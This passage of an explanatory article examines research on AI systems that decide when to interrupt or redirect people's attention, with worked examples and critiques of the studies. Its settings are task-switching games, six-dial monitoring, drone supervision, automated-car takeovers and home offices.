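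That last figure shows a weakness in the rule. The break-even point here is a risk of about 1 in 2.7 million, and a car that interrupted its driver for every risk above that would interrupt her constantly. Almost none of the alerts would precede anything she noticed, so she would learn to ignore them. The harm assigned to an interruption therefore has to include how much a needless alert makes her more likely to ignore the next one, which is much harder to estimate than the harm of a minute spent rereading.

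An AI agent's question is usually closer to the e-mail, since a two-minute delay typically costs only two minutes of a machine's time.

### How long people would let a message wait

Talypova and colleagues asked people how much delay they would accept. Each participant read descriptions of three of six imagined situations, such as being an air traffic controller, watching television with friends, or reading a newspaper on a phone in an automated car that would reach its exit in five minutes. The analysis covered the 163 of 265 participants who passed every check for careful reading.

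People accepted a delay of several minutes at most in 93 percent of answers about critical work messages and 83 percent of answers about important private messages. For everyday private messages, 62 percent of answers accepted a delay of an hour or several hours, or expressed a preference for not receiving the message at all. That share was 40 percent for routine work messages.

The delay people would accept depended on the situation as well as the message. They were more willing to hold back important private messages at work than at home or in the automated car. The odds that they would accept a longer delay to a critical work message were about seven times as high when they imagined being an IT programmer as when they imagined being an air traffic controller. A single setting for "urgent" would therefore suit few people for a whole day.

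These answers probably overstate how much delay people would tolerate in practice. Respondents read about a system that seemed to work as intended and always interrupted soon enough to prevent harm. They weren't asked to imagine learning hours later that the software had misjudged a message.

### Learning by trial and error

Writing rules for every message and situation would take too long, so recent systems learn when to interrupt. Reinforcement learning is a way for software to learn by trial and error. At each step, the software observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward, but it isn't shown the right action. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule that assigns an action to each state, to collect as much reward as it can over time.

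Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the software tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next one, and so on. Suppose that moving a person to another task costs 1 point at once, because she needs a moment to find her place, and then earns half a point at each of the next five steps. With γ at 0.9, the switch is worth about 0.84 points in total. If staying put earns nothing, the software learns to switch, even though the first result of switching is a penalty.

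Wintersberger and Michahelles (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Attention Management in Human-Machine Cooperation*, applied this to a player with two games of Tetris running who can attend to only one at a time. The state was a map of the filled and empty squares on both boards. At each step, the software could stay with the current game or switch to the other. Its reward combined the number of lines cleared with the stack's height, number of holes and surface unevenness.

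Other programs, also trained by reinforcement learning, played the games in place of people, and the researchers added a pause of 0.2 seconds after each switch to simulate human slowness. Even with the boards narrowed from ten columns to four and fewer kinds of block, training took 70 million steps. At one step a second, that would be more than two years of nonstop play, so the software could hardly have learned from a human player.

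This dependence on simulated users limits the whole approach. A policy that suits a simulated player who recovers in exactly 0.2 seconds may exhaust a person who has to look over the board again after every switch.

### The balancing game

*Supporting Task Switching with Reinforcement Learning* (Lingler, Talypova and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that also decides when to switch a person between two tasks, but makes the switch automatically instead of suggesting it. The system trains on a more realistic simulated user, which has limited vision and takes time to react. This user is based on computational rationality, the assumption that people do as well as they can within their limits. Because training penalises switches that the simulated user can't cope with, the system learns a schedule that a person has some chance of following.

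The researchers then tested the system with people playing a difficult game that required balancing two tasks at once. People performed significantly better when the system switched for them than when they decided for themselves. The system made them switch more often, and at more difficult moments, yet they rated their workload as lower.

The lower workload is the most interesting result, since more frequent and harder switches should be more tiring. A plausible explanation is that deciding when to switch is itself work. Players who manage their own attention have to keep wondering about the task they aren't looking at, and the system relieves them of that. The comparison with self-management can't separate this relief from the benefit of better timing, so a much simpler system might provide part of the gain.

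The experiment is part of a project at IT:U, a university in Linz, Austria. According to IT:U's *AITentive*, the project aims to find the best moments to interrupt people, using strategies a person could not manage alone. The group has since studied whether the kind of multitasking matters (Lingler, Talypova and Wintersberger, *Evaluating the Effect of Different Multitasking Conditions in AI-Supported Attention Management Systems*, 2025).

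The number of tasks matters. *Scaling up attention management system for complex multitasking*, a master's thesis from Aalto University in Finland, tested a similar system with two to nine tasks at once. The system cued people before each forced switch, then kept them on the new task for a minimum time so that they could reorient themselves. With up to five tasks, people did better with the system than on their own. It switched them between tasks faster and sent them to the riskiest tasks first, and their reactions did not slow down.

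With six or more tasks, the system stopped scheduling switches, and tasks failed because nobody attended to them. The thesis calls this the "mute barrier".

The number of tasks one person can supervise is always limited. Suppose each visit to a task lasts at least 1.5 seconds, each switch takes half a second, and a task fails after 10 seconds without attention. If a person visits N tasks in turn, each task waits 2N − 1.5 seconds between visits, which is 8.5 seconds with five tasks and 10.5 with six. With six tasks, the best policy would be to give up one and save the other five. A system that stops interrupting instead loses more tasks than necessary, and a person who relies on it could easily think the silence means all is well.

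### Six dials and a moving guide

Besides helping people choose between tasks, software could help someone watching several displays choose where to look from one second to the next. Gasse, Lingler and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Attention Management Systems for Dynamic Monitoring Tasks*, tested two ways of doing this with the dial task that John Senders made famous. Fifteen people watched six dials whose pointers moved at different speeds, and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a line. They gained a point for each correct press and lost one for each wrong press.

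One form of help was a gaze bubble, a small green circle that glided from dial to dial to guide the viewer's gaze. The other was a set of ambient cues, orange-red lights that came on beside a dial and could be noticed in peripheral vision. Both used nearly the same simple rule, which selected a dial when its pointer was close to the line and moving towards it. If several dials qualified at once, all their ambient cues lit up, while the bubble went to the one ranked highest on a fixed list.

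Each person did 24 runs of 90 seconds, eight with each of the two forms of help and eight with none. Half the runs used an easy arrangement of the dials, and half used a hard one that required more eye movement.

| | Mean score | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 51.6 | – |
| Ambient cues | 52.3 | 53.6% |
| Gaze bubble | 47.6 | 58.9% |

People followed the bubble more often than the ambient cues, but the bubble lowered their scores by about 4 points, or 8 percent. The cues made no significant difference, but the experiment had only 15 people and can't rule out a small benefit. The 95 percent confidence interval for the cues' effect runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of nearly 3.

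Gasse and colleagues also report that the hard arrangement lowered scores significantly only when people had no help, and conclude that the effect of the help depended on difficulty. Their figures don't support that conclusion. Scores dropped 3.2 points without help and about 1 point with either form of it, but the difference between those drops was well within what chance could produce. The idea is worth testing with more people, because help that matters only when the job gets hard would still be useful.

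The bubble's design probably explains much of the harm. When two pointers approached their lines at the same time, it drew the eye towards one and away from the other. It also did not adjust for where the person was already looking. Six participants found it too fast, and some of them also found it distracting and hard to ignore when it was wrong. Seven described the ambient cues as helpful. One said that cues at the edge of vision made it possible to watch one dial while preparing for the next. Participants generally wanted fewer, more accurate suggestions.

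Pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, did not differ between the three conditions. The guidance therefore had no measurable effect on workload, whereas the switching system in the balancing game reduced it.

The share of suggestions that people follow is also a poor measure of success. A person who sees a pointer nearing its line may look at that dial anyway, and the experiment could not exclude those looks from the count. The results do show that people can follow a guide's suggestions and perform worse as a result.

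### Highlighting for a particular person

Gasse and colleagues suspect that their simple rule was part of the problem, and that guidance would work better if it adapted to what the person had already seen. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (Klößner, Belo and colleagues, 2026) describes initial work on such a system for someone who supervises four delivery drones. The screen has eight icons for each drone, which show information such as its battery level, speed and whether its rotors work. The software decides which of the 32 icons to highlight at each moment.

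The state has three parts: the true value of every icon, the value the simulated supervisor believes it has, and which icons are highlighted. Her beliefs are correct at the start but become outdated as the drones fly and the values change. A gaze model predicts which icon she will look at next, and is more likely to pick a highlighted one. When she looks at an icon, her belief about it becomes correct.

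For each step, the reward is

R = −Σ w × |actual value − believed value| − H × number of highlights

The sum runs over all 32 icons, and w is each icon's importance. For example, a rotor has a weight of 100, and the distance to a drone's destination has a weight of 1. H is a penalty of 500 for every highlight on the screen, because each highlight draws attention away from something else.

The penalty makes the software use highlights sparingly. The score drops by 100 points for each step in which a supervisor wrongly believes that a rotor is working, and by 500 for a highlight that lasts one step. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, such a highlight improves the total score only if it corrects her belief more than five steps sooner than she would have corrected it herself.

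In one simulated episode, a drone met dangerous winds just as a failed rotor recovered. The software highlighted the rotor, and removed the highlight after the simulated supervisor had looked at the wind speed and then the rotor. It never highlighted the wind speed, which was still dangerous, because the supervisor had already checked it. A fixed rule that highlighted every critical value for five seconds would have drawn the supervisor back to a value it had already checked.

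In other episodes the software failed to highlight a critical situation. Klößner and colleagues call the results preliminary and have not yet tried the system with people. It has adapted only to a simulated person, so "personalised" describes the goal better than the present system.

Real people may also look at an icon without taking it in. Durant and colleagues, who built another guidance platform, say people miss things because they sample their surroundings poorly. Better highlighting could correct that, but a tired supervisor can look straight at a wind speed and not register that it has doubled. If the software removes the warning because she looked at the number, she loses it while she still needs it.

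### Does a gain in a game carry over?

Games are unusually well suited to software that decides when to interrupt, because a program connected to a game can read the exact state of every task, the score defines success, and mistakes harm nobody. Cars meet these conditions less fully, and homes even less so.

| | Balancing game | Automated car | Home office |
|---|---|---|---|
| What software can observe | Both tasks | The road, as far as the sensors detect it, and perhaps the driver's screen | The computer, but little of the household |
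| How it can measure success | The score | Safety margins, since crashes are too rare to learn from | No agreed measure |
| What a badly timed switch costs | Points | Possibly a life | A few minutes, or a missed error |

Wintersberger and Michahelles made an early attempt to apply the method to driving. In their simulation, an automated car in a city had to hand over control within a 10-second window. The software's input was ten points along the road ahead, and at each step it either issued the takeover request or waited. A simulated driver took over one second after the request. The reward depended on how steadily the car held its lane position over the next 10 seconds. After about half a million steps, the software had learned to hand over mainly on straight roads.

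This confirms that the software can find a pattern, but the researchers had created that pattern by programming the simulated driver to steer better on straight roads than in curves. The software also had no information about what the driver was doing, so it could not have waited for her to finish a sentence.

To wait for a good moment, software also needs to know early that a handover is coming. UN Regulation 157 requires that the driver have at least 10 seconds to respond to a request. If software may delay the request by up to 10 seconds, the car needs to foresee the handover 20 seconds ahead, which is 722 metres at 130 km/h. It can easily do this for a motorway exit but not for a sensor failure.

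Better simulated drivers might help train software to decide when to interrupt. In *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation Under Uncertainty*, Jokinen, Kujala and Oulasvirta (2021) modelled a driver who divides her attention between the road and another task, and compared the model with people in a simulator. AttDrive, the Austrian doctoral project on drivers as supervisors, plans to develop new models of this kind and use them to train an attention management system. According to FFG, the system should guide the driver between the road and her other task, with cues that help her resume each one. The project will test the system in a static driving simulator.

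AttDrive's stated goal is to let drivers do other things part of the time while still fully meeting their duty to monitor. At Level 2 this is nearly a contradiction, because the driver must watch the road the whole time. At best, the system could time a driver's glances away from the road so that they do less harm than the ones she would take anyway. At Level 3 the driver has no continuous duty to monitor, and the system would have a more modest job, such as preparing her for a takeover that the car can already predict.

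In a home office, software on a laptop might interpret a pause in typing as a breakpoint and deliver a message just as the worker leaves to answer the door. The software also has no score to learn from. IT:U states that interruptions and task switching can cut productivity at work by up to 40 percent, but Wintersberger and Michahelles took the same figure from a *Forbes* column, which is a weak basis for deciding how much harm each interruption does.

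Overseeing AI agents is probably the most promising use at home. The agents run on computers, so a scheduler can detect which one has stopped, how long it has waited and whether the decision it needs is reversible. Those facts determine much of D(t) in the cost rule. The scheduler would still have to estimate C(0), how much an interruption would disrupt the person, but a wrong estimate would usually waste only a minute or two.

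### What happens when the guide is wrong?

A guide can err by directing people to the wrong place or by failing to direct them at all. Wrong directions are easier to study, because people complain about them. If following a correct suggestion gains a person g points and following a wrong one loses her l, a guide that is right with probability a is worth following only if

a > l/(g + l)

If a wrong suggestion does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the guide must be right more than two thirds of the time to help overall. With a better rule, it should be able to do that on a screen with six dials.

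Omissions are more dangerous in a car, because the guide would depend on the same sensors as the automation. Suppose the sensors detect 99 percent of all hazards, and a driver without a guide happens to be looking at the road in time for 60 percent of all hazards. She then gets a guide that makes her look up for every hazard the sensors detect. She comes to rely on it, and at other times looks at the road only 30 percent of the time.

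The driver now sees 99.3 percent of hazards in time, up from 60 percent. Of every 100 hazards, the car detects 99, and it could probably have handled most of those without her. But for the one it misses, when she is the only protection, her chance of looking in time has fallen from 60 percent to 30. An experiment that counted all hazards equally would show only the overall improvement.

A guide could avoid some of this by also prompting drivers to look at intervals based on speed and the type of road, regardless of what the sensors have found. But drivers would find most of these prompts pointless and might stop complying.

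### Losing the habit of managing attention

People who always let software decide when to switch tasks may get worse at deciding for themselves, which would be a version of Bainbridge's irony about lost practice. The Aalto system, for example, managed people's attention with up to five tasks but stopped with six, so anyone who depended on it would have had to take over when the work was hardest, without recent practice.

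Shahu and colleagues also worry about "metacognitive laziness" in offices that use AI. The term, which they borrow from research on students, means leaving the planning and checking of one's own thinking to a machine. They prefer tools that adapt to how someone works and occasionally suggest a break to tools that impose rigid periods of concentration, and they want workers to keep their autonomy.

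There is little evidence on whether people lose their skill at switching tasks when software decides for them. *Task switching promotes switch readiness*, by Mendl, Bratzke and Dreisbach, reports laboratory experiments with both forced and voluntary switches, in which switching tasks made people readier to switch again. Software that switches people between tasks may therefore not make them slower to switch in the short term. But the experiments cover only the next few moments, while a skill would fade over months. Being ready to switch is also different from knowing when to switch, and people who switch too readily may be easier to distract.

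Researchers could test whether people lose skill by giving them such a system for several weeks, turning it off without warning, and comparing them with people who had never used one. Klößner and colleagues list loss of skill and excessive reliance among the open questions. IT:U is studying how working with AI changes the way people work and learn.

### Who sets the priorities?

Every attention management system reflects a judgement about what matters. In the drone system, the researchers weighted a rotor 100 times as heavily as the distance to the destination and set a penalty of 500 points for each highlight. If they doubled that penalty, a one-step highlight for a rotor would have to prevent more than ten steps of error, instead of more than five, to be worth showing. The supervisor would see fewer warnings and might never find out that the penalty had changed.

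An employer could use the same numbers to serve its own interests. If a company gave a high weight to avoiding interruptions to reports and a low weight to checking an AI agent's work, it would get more reports and less supervision, even if no manager told anyone to neglect the agent. The conflict is sharper at home, where the same software might rank a message from a child's school against one from a customer.

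Talypova and colleagues conclude that people would welcome software that manages interruptions, provided they feel in control of it. The features they asked about included emergency contacts whose messages always get through. With this simple safeguard, the software doesn't have to work out how important a contact such as a school is.

Control also covers what the software may observe. Participants rated how comfortable they would be with five kinds of data collection, from 1 (completely uncomfortable) to 7 (completely comfortable).

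| Data collected | At home | In an automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Open programs and similar system data | 3.84 | 4.32 |
| Heart rate and other bodily signals | 3.82 | 4.91 |
| Eye tracking | 3.15 | 4.39 |
| Recordings of the screen | 2.93 | 3.84 |
| Video of the user | 2.54 | 3.20 |

At home, none of the five reached the neutral point of 4. People may accept more monitoring in a car because the danger is obvious, or because a living room is more private. In a car, they were also much more comfortable with eye tracking than with video, although eye tracking normally requires a camera aimed at the face. They may care more about what the system keeps than which sensor it uses, though the survey did not ask about that directly.

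These answers favour a system that uses little data and lets the worker rank her own messages. Safety alerts need different treatment because a tired or busy person, or her employer, may rank them too low. Regulation 157 already removes one such choice by requiring the built-in screen to switch off at a takeover request.
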